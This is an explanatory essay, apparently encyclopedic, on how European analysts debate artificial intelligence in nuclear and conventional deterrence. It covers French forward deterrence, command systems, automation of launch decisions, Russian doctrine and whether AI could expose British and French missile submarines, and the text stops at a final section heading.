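# Artificial intelligence in European thinking about deterrence

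## What is deterrence in Europe, and where can AI enter it?

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. European states practise it with nuclear weapons, conventional forces and promises to defend one another. Deterrence depends on information, because a government has to notice an attack, assess it and get its orders through. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do some of that work faster than people. Since the late 2010s, European analysts and governments have debated whether this makes deterrence stronger or weaker, and which decisions must stay with people.

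### Denial, punishment and the second strike

A small state can try to deter a larger neighbour from seizing one of its islands in two ways. It can mine the beaches and station anti-ship missiles behind them so that a landing would probably fail, which is deterrence by denial. Or it can threaten to destroy the attacker's main port if the landing goes ahead, which is deterrence by punishment. Nuclear deterrence in Europe is mostly deterrence by punishment. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure of June 2026, the French Ministry for the Armed Forces refuses to treat nuclear weapons as battlefield weapons and bases their effect on the certainty of unacceptable damage.

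The threat against the port works only if it is credible, which means the large state must believe that the neighbour could hit the port and that it would, knowing that the large state might hit back. The neighbour's willingness is easier to believe in than an ally's, if the missiles belong to the ally. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to protect allies with its own forces, so it would have to risk its own cities for someone else's island. Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy in 1961 whether he would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and got no reply, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ran in the Hindustan Times as *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*.

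Now suppose the neighbour has nuclear missiles and keeps them all in one hangar. The large state could destroy the hangar first and then take the island. An attack on an adversary's nuclear forces and their command systems is called a counterforce attack. If the neighbour moves its missiles to a submarine that the large state cannot find, it gains a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate.

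The hangar example also illustrates strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. If both states keep their missiles in hangars, whoever fires first gains an advantage, and both know it. If both keep their missiles on submarines instead, neither gains much by firing first, so both can wait.

### Who deters whom

When European governments think about deterrence, they mostly have Russia in mind. Russia holds the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and in May 2026 it moved some warheads to Belarus and held joint nuclear exercises there, according to *The bear with the bomb*, a policy brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

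The European members of NATO rely first on the United States to deter Russia. The American guarantee combines troops in Europe, nuclear bombs stored on allied soil and joint planning in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1967. The bombs are in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) explains that the host countries' pilots train to deliver them, under an arrangement known as nuclear sharing. Any use would need permission from both Washington and the host country. According to the Hindustan Times report, officials in Paris and many other capitals suspect that the rest of the American arsenal exists to protect America, which would leave these bombs as the only American nuclear weapons protecting Europe. Washington is deliberately vague about whether this is so.

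Britain keeps its own nuclear weapons on submarines only, with at least one always on patrol. It builds the submarines and warheads itself and takes the missiles from the United States. Britain assigns its submarines to the defence of NATO, but only the prime minister can authorise them to fire, so the same newspaper report's phrase "under NATO command" is loose. Britain also seems to have decided to host American air-delivered bombs again, according to Camille Grand's preface to the ECFR brief.

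France carries its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft, and takes no part in the Nuclear Planning Group. According to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, it has four submarines armed with M51 ballistic missiles, which have a range of about 10,000 km. At least one submarine is always at sea, and their role is to deliver a second strike. Rafale jets carry a shorter-range cruise missile, the ASMPA-R, from three air bases or from the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. Aircraft are visible, unlike submarines, so a president can move them as a signal, and can also call them back.

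London, Paris and Washington make their nuclear decisions separately. NATO counts this as an advantage because an attacker has to guess how three capitals would react instead of one. But Britain and France have moved closer together. In the Northwood declaration of July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and a joint nuclear steering group first met that December.

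### Forward deterrence

On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany that he had ordered an increase in the number of French nuclear warheads. In the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), he cited better defences among France's competitors, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries and the spread of nuclear weapons. This is the first increase since 1992, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. France will no longer publish warhead totals, so outsiders will have to guess the size of the increase. The usual estimate before the speech was 290 warheads.

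The other half of the speech introduced forward deterrence, a policy of involving European allies in France's nuclear posture. Partners may take part in nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces. France may also send parts of its strategic air force to their territory when circumstances call for it. The French president alone will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Macron ruled out sharing the planning or execution of that decision. France alone will also define the "vital interests" that its weapons protect, and it keeps the definition deliberately vague.

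He also declined to offer a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. So forward deterrence is not extended deterrence as defined above. France says that its vital interests have a European dimension and leaves Moscow to interpret that. Florian Galleri, a deterrence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees a contradiction. He told the Associated Press for *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026) that backing a collective defence requires some joint planning, even if Paris firmly keeps the decision to itself.

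It is not entirely clear whether any French aircraft sent to allied airfields would bring nuclear warheads. AP wrote of nuclear-armed aircraft, but analysts at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, point out that Macron spoke only of "elements" of the strategic air forces and never explicitly mentioned moving warheads abroad. The French text supports Ifri's reading. In either case, French crews would fly the jets, so allied pilots would have no role in delivering the weapons, unlike in nuclear sharing.

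Macron's speech named eight states in nuclear dialogue with Paris: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Two more have joined since, so older articles give lower counts. Norway became the ninth in late May, as reported in Defense News' *Norway becomes ninth country to sign up for French nuclear deterrence* (2026). Finland became the tenth on 14 September with the President of the Republic of Finland's *Joint Statement on Finland’s Participation in French Forward Deterrence* (2026). According to Boursorama's *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée* (2026), the count was still ten on 3 December, when the Danish prime minister was due in Paris to sign a declaration of intent, a day after the Netherlands had signed a similar agreement. Both agreements formalise existing partnerships and add no new members. Italy has declined to join, and the three Baltic states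 are not in the group.

The partner countries differ in how involved they are. France runs ten steering groups, one per country, and officials in the partner states call each other to compare what Paris has told them. Norway and Finland will not host nuclear weapons in peacetime. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces* (2026) lists three countries that have held joint exercises with France. Germany did so in July, Britain in October, when Typhoon fighters escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike, and Sweden in November. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the whole process to take 10 to 15 years, but Macron leaves office in May 2027.

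### Rules, learning and language

People use "AI" for several kinds of software, and the differences matter in a command centre. Rule-based automation follows instructions written by people. For example, a warning system might sound an alarm whenever two satellites and one radar detect a launch within one minute. An engineer can read that rule, question it and shorten the window to thirty seconds.

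Machine-learning programs learn from data. For example, engineers show a program thousands of radar tracks, each correctly labelled "missile", "aircraft" or "flock of birds", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its own labels mostly match. Nobody writes the rule the program uses to classify tracks, and often the engineers can't state it afterwards. The result is usually a probability, such as 87 per cent "missile", and someone still has to decide how to respond.

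A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike the radar classifier, which does one narrow task, a model trained this way can summarise reports, translate intercepted messages, draft plans and answer an officer's questions on nearly any subject, all in fluent prose.

### One crisis, from sensor to order

In a Baltic version of this example, the island belongs to one of France's ten partners, and the large state is loading ships and moving missile launchers towards the coast. France would respond through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders.

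There is little public evidence on AI in the French nuclear chain. Macron did not mention AI at Île Longue, and the ministry does not mention it in its brochure. These omissions prove little, because the government has stopped publishing even the size of its arsenal. But without official confirmation in these documents, the uses of machine learning described below are conjecture, though technically plausible.

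AI can first enter deterrence through intelligence analysis. Ships take days to load, which gives analysts time to judge whether they are watching preparations for an invasion or an exercise. Machine learning could count vehicles in satellite images and flag a port whose traffic has changed, and a language model could summarize a night's intercepted messages in a page. Macron has promised the partners joint work on threats and intelligence, but he did not say what software would support it.

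After a missile is launched, satellites can detect its heat and radars can track it. France and Germany are planning a European warning system that would use both, called JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout). The French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, outlines it in the Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*. Satellites and ground radars would send data to a centre that analyses it and alerts decision-makers in all the partner nations. The centre is an obvious place for machine learning, which could separate real tracks from clutter or predict where a missile will land. Vautrin confirms that the centre would analyse data but doesn't specify how. Rule-based automation is much more likely, since modern radars depend on it. The ministry's brochure presents JEWEL as protection against conventional ballistic missiles, which places it outside the nuclear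 chain. But sensors that detect a launch cannot identify the warhead, so JEWEL's alerts would matter to nuclear decisions too.

While the warning centre works, planners prepare options. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces lists the steps for aircraft: reserve the jets, move them to the nuclear bases, send the carrier to sea, load the missiles, disperse, take off, and form a raid that can still turn back until the president gives the order. More submarines can also leave port. France keeps the option of a single nuclear strike, never to be repeated, to warn an attacker who has misjudged French interests that the nature of the conflict has changed. A decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends options but leaves the formal decision to a person, could help with much of this, since working out fuel, tankers and routes past air defences is routine calculation.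 Asking a language model how Moscow would interpret the carrier's departure is a different kind of task, and nothing in the French documents suggests that anyone in the chain does this.

The president then decides alone. France and Britain have both pledged that humans will make this decision, so AI could influence it only indirectly, through the description of events and the list of options given to the leader.

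The president's order travels through hardened operations centres and over secure links with backups. The prime minister is responsible for a separate system of checks, which assures the president that nobody can use the weapons except as he directs. AI could find a working link when an enemy jams the others, or detect an intruder in the network. The ministry confirms that the links have backups but does not mention using AI for either task.

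Delivery is the last nuclear step. The M51 missile flies a ballistic path through space, while the ASMPA-R manoeuvres from high altitude down to very low. The ministry credits French missiles with stealth, jamming and decoys. Machine learning could in principle help a missile recognise a defending radar and choose its response, but no French document cited here claims that it does. The ministry also describes supercomputers that have helped to guarantee the warheads since France ended nuclear testing in 1996. They run physics models checked against laboratory experiments, so they are not evidence of AI in the weapons.

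Conventional forces would be fighting over the island long before anyone considered a nuclear order. France wants them strong enough to manage an escalation below the nuclear threshold, and Vautrin lists air defence, interceptor drones, faster cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). AI could help find targets for these weapons or steer them. Cyber forces also belong in this group. Machine learning can help defenders notice intrusions and help attackers find a way into systems, possibly including those of a warning centre.

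The public record does contain a confirmed case in this outer ring. In April 2025, NATO's communications agency announced that it had bought Maven Smart System NATO, a data platform from the American company Palantir, for the command that runs allied operations. NATO listed machine learning and large language models among the platform's functions. In the island crisis, that command would be using such tools to follow the ships while the French submarines were still on routine patrol.

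## Does AI weaken or strengthen deterrence?

AI would strengthen deterrence by denial if NATO's software tracked the large state's ships so well that the state's generals expected the landing to fail and called it off. But if the same software also tracked the state's nuclear missile launchers, which survive by moving around, the generals may fear losing them and be tempted to fire early. Much of the European argument is about which effect is larger. It relies mostly on reasoning, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war and all of them keep their command systems secret.

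### Uncertainty can tempt or restrain

*Europe's Evolving Deterrence Discourse* (Morgan and Péczeli, 2021) collects essays from both sides of this argument. Laura Siddi takes the more worried view of AI in her chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence: A View from Europe", though she ends up undecided.

Siddi worries first that AI could threaten an adversary's ability to retaliate. Software that sorts data on the adversary's forces makes surprises less likely, which reassures all sides, but it may also find the forces needed for a second strike. Siddi also worries that attackers will escape blame. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster, while victims still struggle to prove who carried them out, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment. The danger grows if the intruder is inside a nuclear network, where spying and sabotage can look alike.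 Finally, weapons that operate without human supervision could accidentally start a war.

She then makes the opposite argument, that if nobody can be sure what the other side's machines would do, states might avoid any offensive move that could set off an escalation.

Both halves of Siddi's argument are plausible, but they involve different kinds of uncertainty. A state is tempted to attack when it doubts it would be caught, and holds back when it doubts it could control the victim's response. Siddi treats these as the same ambiguity working in two directions, so we can't tell from her chapter which effect would be stronger in a given crisis. Uncertainty also restrains governments only if they know how uncertain they are, and a leader who trusts a faulty program does not.

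Siddi's best-known phrase, "security dilemma 3.0", builds on the idea of the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for defence, its neighbour can't tell that the purpose is defensive and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Siddi suggests that AI could add a new version in which technological progress itself looks like a threat, so states try to outdo each other in innovation. AI can also distort the perceptions that drive the dilemma, through targeted disinformation that sways a country's public or divides its alliances. Software makes the older problem worse because its purpose is hard to observe. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether an image classifier in a rival's command centre is used to detect landing ships or nuclear launchers.

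### The alarmed case

Two years before Siddi's chapter, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a Euro-Atlantic volume on AI and nuclear risk, the first of three regional studies. In it, 14 experts examined why machine learning and autonomy might become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states. One chapter has "the destabilizing prospects of artificial intelligence" in its title.

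Anja Kaspersen and Chris King argued in that volume that better surveillance could undermine nuclear stability. They also warned, in a passage that Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote, that autonomy in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons could make them more vulnerable and therefore less predictable, which raises the chance of miscalculation. For instance, if a crewless bomber received a false navigation signal, nobody on board would be there to notice, and neither its owner nor an adversary watching it on radar could be sure where it was going.

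The same literature also includes arguments that AI could strengthen deterrence. Siddi notes that crewless nuclear craft could stay near their targets for longer than crewed ones and might strengthen a second strike. In the SIPRI volume, its editor, Vincent Boulanin, wrote in 2019 that advanced AI could make threat detection more reliable and so avoid some past technical failures.

### Were the missiles safe before AI?

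In the same book as Siddi, Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of the Swiss university ETH Zurich reject the assumption that second-strike forces are secure and that AI is about to expose them. Fears that AI will weaken deterrence depend on that assumption.

States mostly protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, for example in reinforced silos, or by hiding them, on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. Gilli and Gilli, drawing on the work of Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argue that both protections have been eroding for more than thirty years. Better guidance allowed missiles to land close enough to destroy a silo. Submarine-launched missiles, once useful mainly against cities, became accurate enough to target an enemy's nuclear forces. Newer fuses compensate for errors in a warhead's path by detonating the warhead slightly earlier or later. Better sensors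 and faster data links on satellites and drones made hiding harder. None of this depended on recent machine learning, and Gilli and Gilli think AI at most speeds up the trend.

This answers those who blame AI for the whole problem, but it is less convincing to those who worry about the last few percentage points in an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy them all. If a state has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it is about 82 per cent. A small technical gain at the end of a long trend could therefore matter a great deal. Even at 99 per cent, though, the attacker would run almost a one-in-five risk of nuclear retaliation, and no attacker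 could know the true figures in advance.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Horowitz (2026) gives practical reasons to doubt that AI will bring anyone close to such odds. The attacker must locate all the launchers at the same moment, perhaps across an enormous country, while their owner tries to hide them. It must then pass their positions to its strike forces, and the launchers may move before the weapons arrive. Horowitz also doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough to expose missile submarines. He concedes that both judgements depend on how fast AI, batteries and communications improve.

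AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Gilli and Gilli expect it to help air defences combine signals from many radars, which could expose stealth aircraft and protect mobile launchers from them. They expect fixed silos to become more vulnerable, but decline to predict whether AI will do more to help those hiding mobile launchers or those hunting them.

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), breaks the problem down by military task. Some tasks belong to a first strike, whether launched on a warning of attack or without one. Others disrupt the adversary's command systems by spoiling its targeting, deceiving its sensors or cutting its communications. The rest protect a second strike by hiding forces, defending them or delegating the authority to launch. The study covers AI along with hypersonic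 missiles, cyber weapons, directed energy and space systems, and discusses AI separately under both disruption and delegation.

Those two uses of AI are connected, because an improvement in one state's ability to disrupt command can make another state's launch arrangements more dangerous. A government that expects an enemy to disable its sensors and cut its communications in the first minutes of a war may give launch authority in advance to people further down the chain of command, or even, as the HCSS list allows, to "non-human systems".

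Ellison and colleagues conclude in their HCSS study that emerging technologies are set to harm strategic stability in two ways. A government may come to believe that its own first strike would succeed, or its adversary may believe that it is preparing one and feel pressure to use its own weapons before losing them. The second can happen even if the technology doesn't work. On this point the study is closest to Siddi, and the Gillis' history of fuses and sensors is least reassuring. Ellison and colleagues complain that the debate is often alarmist and unspecific, and admit that their own analysis strays into abstraction because the evidence is so thin.

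### Who would hand over the decision?

Vulnerability is dangerous partly because frightened governments might respond by letting machines retaliate for them. Gilli and Gilli looked for this reaction in the past and say they found no examples.

Gilli and Gilli's main example is from the Soviet Union. Late in the Cold War, as American counterforce capabilities improved, Moscow considered Dead Hand, a system that would have retaliated without any human decision. The Soviet military objected, and one of the colonels who worked on such systems later called the idea "complete madness". The Soviet Union built Perimeter instead. A leader who feared an incoming strike could activate it, passing the decision to a few duty officers in a bunker, who would retaliate only after checking certain conditions. According to Gilli and Gilli, this took pressure off the leader to decide within minutes. Horowitz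 notes that accounts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it, but in most of them human commanders also make the decision to launch.

China is their other case. Its nuclear forces were vulnerable to an American first strike for decades, yet it kept its land-based missiles on low alert, long sent its submarines to sea without nuclear weapons, and did not rush to automate. According to Ellison and colleagues, China has since been expanding its arsenal and adapting its posture. But building more missiles is an old response to vulnerability and doesn't involve giving decisions to software, so the Gillis' point largely holds.

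The Soviet case supports their argument less firmly than they suggest. They themselves describe Perimeter as partially automated, and Moscow built it because it felt vulnerable. Fear pushed a nuclear power towards automation, though its officers prevented full automation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from only one country and one group of officers.

Gilli and Gilli argue that weaker nuclear states have the strongest reasons to automate and face the greatest obstacles. They use submarines as an example. India's Arihant was out of action for about a year after a crew member left an external hatch open before a dive. A crewless submarine would avoid that mistake, but it would have to interpret currents and conditions that oceanographers still don't fully understand, and an enemy might lure it away or take control of its weapons.

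Their last argument comes from economics. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it and need more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper air travel increased the demand for airports. Machine learning lets people make predictions for less money, so it should increase the demand for judgement, because someone has to decide how far to rely on each prediction. In the warning centre described earlier, a program that labels ten times as many radar tracks gives the duty officer ten times as many labels to assess. Gilli and Gilli sensibly conclude that armed forces must recruit and train people better. But greater demand for good judgement doesn't guarantee that armed forces will have enough of it. Because of automation bias, the officer may start accepting the labels without assessing them.

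Horowitz ranks states similarly, but for a different reason. He predicts that the more confident a government is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Faster but less reliable warning adds little for a government that is sure it can retaliate, though one that feels exposed may accept the risk. He names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted, and contrasts American reluctance with Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, an underwater drone whose existence and readiness observers still dispute.

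Gilli and Gilli find it reassuring that the states most tempted to automate are the least able to do it well. Horowitz disagrees, and his account of how people come to trust new technology makes the same combination look dangerous. At first, users expect more of a technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is then most likely. Disappointment leads them to trust it less than it now deserves, as Union generals did when they kept muzzle-loading rifles during the American Civil War although better ones existed. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. A frightened state with poor engineers might be unable to build a good automated system and still deploy a bad one while expectations are too high.

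It is less clear whether a government would do this. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. Horowitz takes these points seriously and adds that faster detection could give a leader more time to think. He finds logical arguments on both sides and says there is no evidence yet to decide between them.

Russia doesn't fit Horowitz's prediction easily. Its arsenal ought to make it feel secure, yet it is his main example of a state interested in risky automation. Horowitz argues that Russia feels inferior in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons early in a conflict. He also thinks autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn on them. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that confidence in a second strike is not enough to predict how a state will behave.

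AI can also affect a state's confidence in its nuclear forces. This theory predicts that Britain and France will be cautious, because their submarines are hard to find. If AI-assisted surveillance made either government doubt that its submarines could stay hidden, the theory would predict riskier choices from it too.

### A drone attack on the Baltic

Few of these arguments have been put to even a simple test. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) offers a small test. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which also funded it. The researchers reviewed open documents and interviewed experts, then held an unclassified, off-the-record workshop in Washington, where policy specialists and scholars worked through two scripted discussions. Finally, they developed scenarios of the future.

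In the workshop, AI-enabled drones launched a fast and lethal mass attack into the Baltic region. Participants considered seven possible responses and ranked them by how escalatory they seemed:

- Diplomacy and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving the drones) came first, often together.
- Conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers and microwaves came next.
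- Economic sanctions looked like a tool for the medium term, of little use in the emergency.
- A nuclear explosion designed to burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse ranked as the least probable response and the most escalatory.

The nuclear option made the design unusual. Most research is about whether AI could cause nuclear war through an error in warning or command, but this study was about whether a state might deliberately use a special nuclear weapon to disable an enemy's AI. The participants agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable. They worried about proportionality, breaking the taboo on nuclear use and encouraging other states to acquire such weapons.

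Kunertova concludes that AI use alone neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold. Governments respond to what an attack hits, how much damage it does and whether it kills people. A government whose soldiers die in a missile strike on their barracks faces much the same decision whether a person or a program chose the target. Participants even considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones.

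This is persuasive for the case they discussed, and I would not stretch it much further.

The study describes no comparison group that discussed the same attack without AI, so the finding rests on what experts said, not on a measured difference. The experts were also choosing NATO's response over NATO's own territory, where they would be least willing to accept a nuclear explosion. Russia's threshold for nuclear use may be different. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks", explicitly including drones, as a condition for nuclear use.

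The conclusion also allows for accidents. Speed, autonomy and opacity make it harder to tell an attack from a malfunction, and hurried leaders may rely on outputs that an enemy has corrupted. In the study's most plausible future, AI changes how armies fight but does not make adversaries more afraid. In another, which Kunertova calls "minority report", AI brings no decisive military advantage, but fear rises anyway. Nuclear powers then see ordinary improvements in surveillance as a threat to their second-strike capability. This is the security dilemma Siddi describes, driven by hype about AI.

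### What Russia means by deterrence

Zatsepina (2026), of Liverpool John Moores University, argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that nuclear powers don't all share the idea of deterrence assumed so far in this section, and that AI's effect depends on which idea a state holds. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz believed that nuclear weapons make states cautious. Zatsepina concludes that more AI would not do the same under current conditions.

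Her example is Russia, where the term *sderzhivanie*, usually translated as "deterrence", is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly threatens a response if the adversary acts. The Russian version includes active steps to restrain the adversary beforehand, in peace as well as war, and it combines nuclear forces with conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations. In its 2024 policy document, Russia also values keeping adversaries unsure about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thought also includes "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that the opponent reasons their way to the decision Moscow wants.

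The island crisis shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Russia is the large state and moves missile launchers and jams satellite navigation to deter NATO. A NATO program trained on Western assumptions labels these moves as preparation for an attack. NATO disperses its aircraft as a precaution, and a Russian program labels that as preparation too. Both programs worked as intended, yet they made the crisis worse. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without realising that the other will see the act as an escalation.

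Zatsepina also considers how AI might stabilise deterrence. It might analyse a crisis faster and more accurately, help leaders rehearse decisions, suggest what an adversary is trying to protect or help verify arms control agreements. She argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, and that rivals rarely have any of them. These conditions are too strict for some of the uses. Britain could use software to train its own officers in Russian doctrine without Moscow's trust, and this might correct the Western habit of assuming that Russians think alike.

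People misread each other's doctrines long before AI, so her argument holds only if AI makes the misreading worse. It plausibly could, because officers have less time to object and can't inspect the program's reasoning. But she relies on a close reading of doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about what Russia has put into its nuclear systems. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wanted AI to support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say, but this shows only an ambition.

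Kunertova and Zatsepina disagree about secrecy. Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", hiding how sensitive AI systems work so that an attacker can't tell what it would gain or lose by attacking them. Zatsepina wants more transparency, because rivals who can't see what a system does may assume the worst. NATO could reasonably keep the code secret and still tell Moscow what the system is for, but this would reassure Moscow only if Moscow believed it.

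### Denial on the eastern flank

For the countries bordering Russia, conventional deterrence is the more immediate question. An attacker who hopes to seize a piece of territory before the allies can react depends on speed and surprise, and surveillance is supposed to remove the surprise. Kunertova describes software that flags unusual troop movements and combines data from land, sea, air, space and cyber sensors into a single picture. If the software gives the defenders two extra days of warning, they can move troops and mine the beaches.

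Drones can help counter a fast attack because large numbers of cheap aircraft can inflict losses from the first hours, even where a country has too few soldiers. The defenders also need to stop the attacker's drones, and Kunertova recommends layers of passive radar, jamming, directed energy and short-range weapons. She also advises defenders to practise telling routine probing from preparations for a mass attack, using deliberately ambiguous data. If a system raised the alarm at every probe, the defenders would become exhausted and learn to ignore it.

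Large drone formations can also help an invader by overwhelming air defences, and the cost of interceptors is a problem when the attacking drones are cheap. Jamming can break the links between drones, but it is less useful against drones that can navigate autonomously without those links. Whether denial gets stronger depends on which side adapts faster and can afford to keep going.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that such tools work in combat. AI-driven platforms there already turn sensor data into targeting suggestions, and Ukrainian units share targets over an encrypted network so that whichever unit is available can strike. But this evidence comes from a war that deterrence had failed to prevent. It may influence how difficult Russian planners expect another invasion to be, which is how denial would work, but Ukraine's battlefield results can't show what those planners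 have concluded. The Washington workshop can't show this either, because its scenario began with the attack already under way.

AI shows little sign of deterring hostile acts short of armed conflict. Kunertova writes that this routine "gray zone" activity is already changing what counts as normal in Europe. Better sensors have not stopped it. They might still deter an invasion, where the attacker has far more to lose, but there is no known case of AI-enabled surveillance preventing one. Gilli and Gilli called in 2021 for research and wargames to test such claims neutrally. A useful wargame would compare how many Russia specialists go ahead with the same plan for a Baltic attack when NATO has its new sensors and drones and when it does not.

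Conventional tools can affect nuclear deterrence too. The European Leadership Network (2025), a London think tank, warns that AI can influence nuclear outcomes even if no state uses it in nuclear command, because related systems also affect escalation. Short-range drones over a beach don't threaten any state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but long-range drones and sensors that can follow launchers deep inside Russia might, even if NATO bought them to watch ships.

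## Could AI expose British and French missile submarines?

Britain and France rely mainly on submarines for a second strike, and each has only four. The United States has 14, as well as land-based missiles and bombers. No navy can keep all its boats at sea, because submarines need maintenance and crews need rest. The American analyst Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that planners must assume satellites can see any submarine in port. On many days, Britain or France may therefore be able to count on only the one boat on patrol for a second strike.

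Suppose an attacker has an even chance of finding and sinking each submarine at sea, independently of the others. Its chance of sinking them all is 50 per cent if there is only one, but about 0.4 per cent (0.5 to the power of 8) if there are eight. France would still have any nuclear-armed Rafales that survived, but Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own. An improvement in submarine hunting that barely worried the United States could therefore matter a great deal to Britain.

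### How to find a submarine

Most submarine hunting starts with passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to pick up a submarine's noise. In a nuclear submarine, that noise comes from the propeller and the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. Low-frequency sound travels a long way through water, but it bends as temperature, pressure and salinity change. A single listener can usually tell only the direction of the noise, and has to manoeuvre or compare readings with another listener to work out the distance.

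Engineers have made submarines so quiet that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision in the Atlantic between the British submarine HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant. The collision is good evidence that the submarines are quiet. The two navies may also patrol some of the same waters, though one accident can't settle that. If they do, a searcher could ignore much of the ocean.

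Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. Hull coatings absorb some of the pulse, but the larger drawback is that a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, whatever the boat's depth or speed, but only a nearby sensor can detect the distortion. A vessel about 170 metres long leaves a wake, which stirs up layers of water at different temperatures. In some conditions, radar on aircraft or satellites can detect effects of the wake at the surface. These effects are much weaker when the submarine travels slowly and deep, and Stefanick finds no evidence that such radar can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines.

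Uncrewed underwater vehicles can carry these sensors to more places, though with less power and less room. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for Ifri, Furgolle (2026) explains that active sonar quickly drains a drone's batteries, while passive sonar works mainly at low frequencies and needs a long towed antenna. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, so a drone that hears something may have to surface, raise a mast or release a buoy to report it. Furgolle writes that the threat from armed drones to missile submarines in the open ocean "remains to be seen", and treats it as a long-term possibility for the largest and most advanced models.

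### Better processing and better sensors

Machine learning works on what a sensor has already recorded. A program trained on labelled recordings might pick out the faint hum of a submarine's pump among trawlers, whales and rain, where a tired operator would miss it. That would improve the processing, but recording the hum more clearly or from further away would take a better sensor. No program can recover a sound that never reached the microphone. The program also needs examples of what the target sounds like, which navies try hard to keep others from obtaining.

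*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), the most recent study of the question, examines quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, that the gain is incremental, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Part of the gain comes from combining weak signals. Suppose three drones each record a hum too faint to count as a detection. If the software on each drone analyses only its own recording, all three report nothing, but a program that combines the raw recordings may detect that the source of the hum is moving past them at a submarine's pace. Averaging also helps, with diminishing returns. Four independent recordings double a steady signal relative to the noise, and it takes 16 to double it again. Changes in the ocean scramble sound over time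 and distance, which limits the gain further.

Pooling raw recordings requires sending far more data than reporting a contact does. Seabed sensors linked by cable can handle this, but scattered drones mostly can't, even though they have the most weak signals to combine.

False alarms are another problem. Searching a large area means testing for a submarine thousands or millions of times an hour. If a program runs a million tests an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, it raises ten false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the program less sensitive, but it will then miss more submarines with faint signals. Machine learning can improve this trade-off but not remove it. According to Stefanick, tracking software can lose its target beyond a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power.

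### Nineteen drones and one submarine

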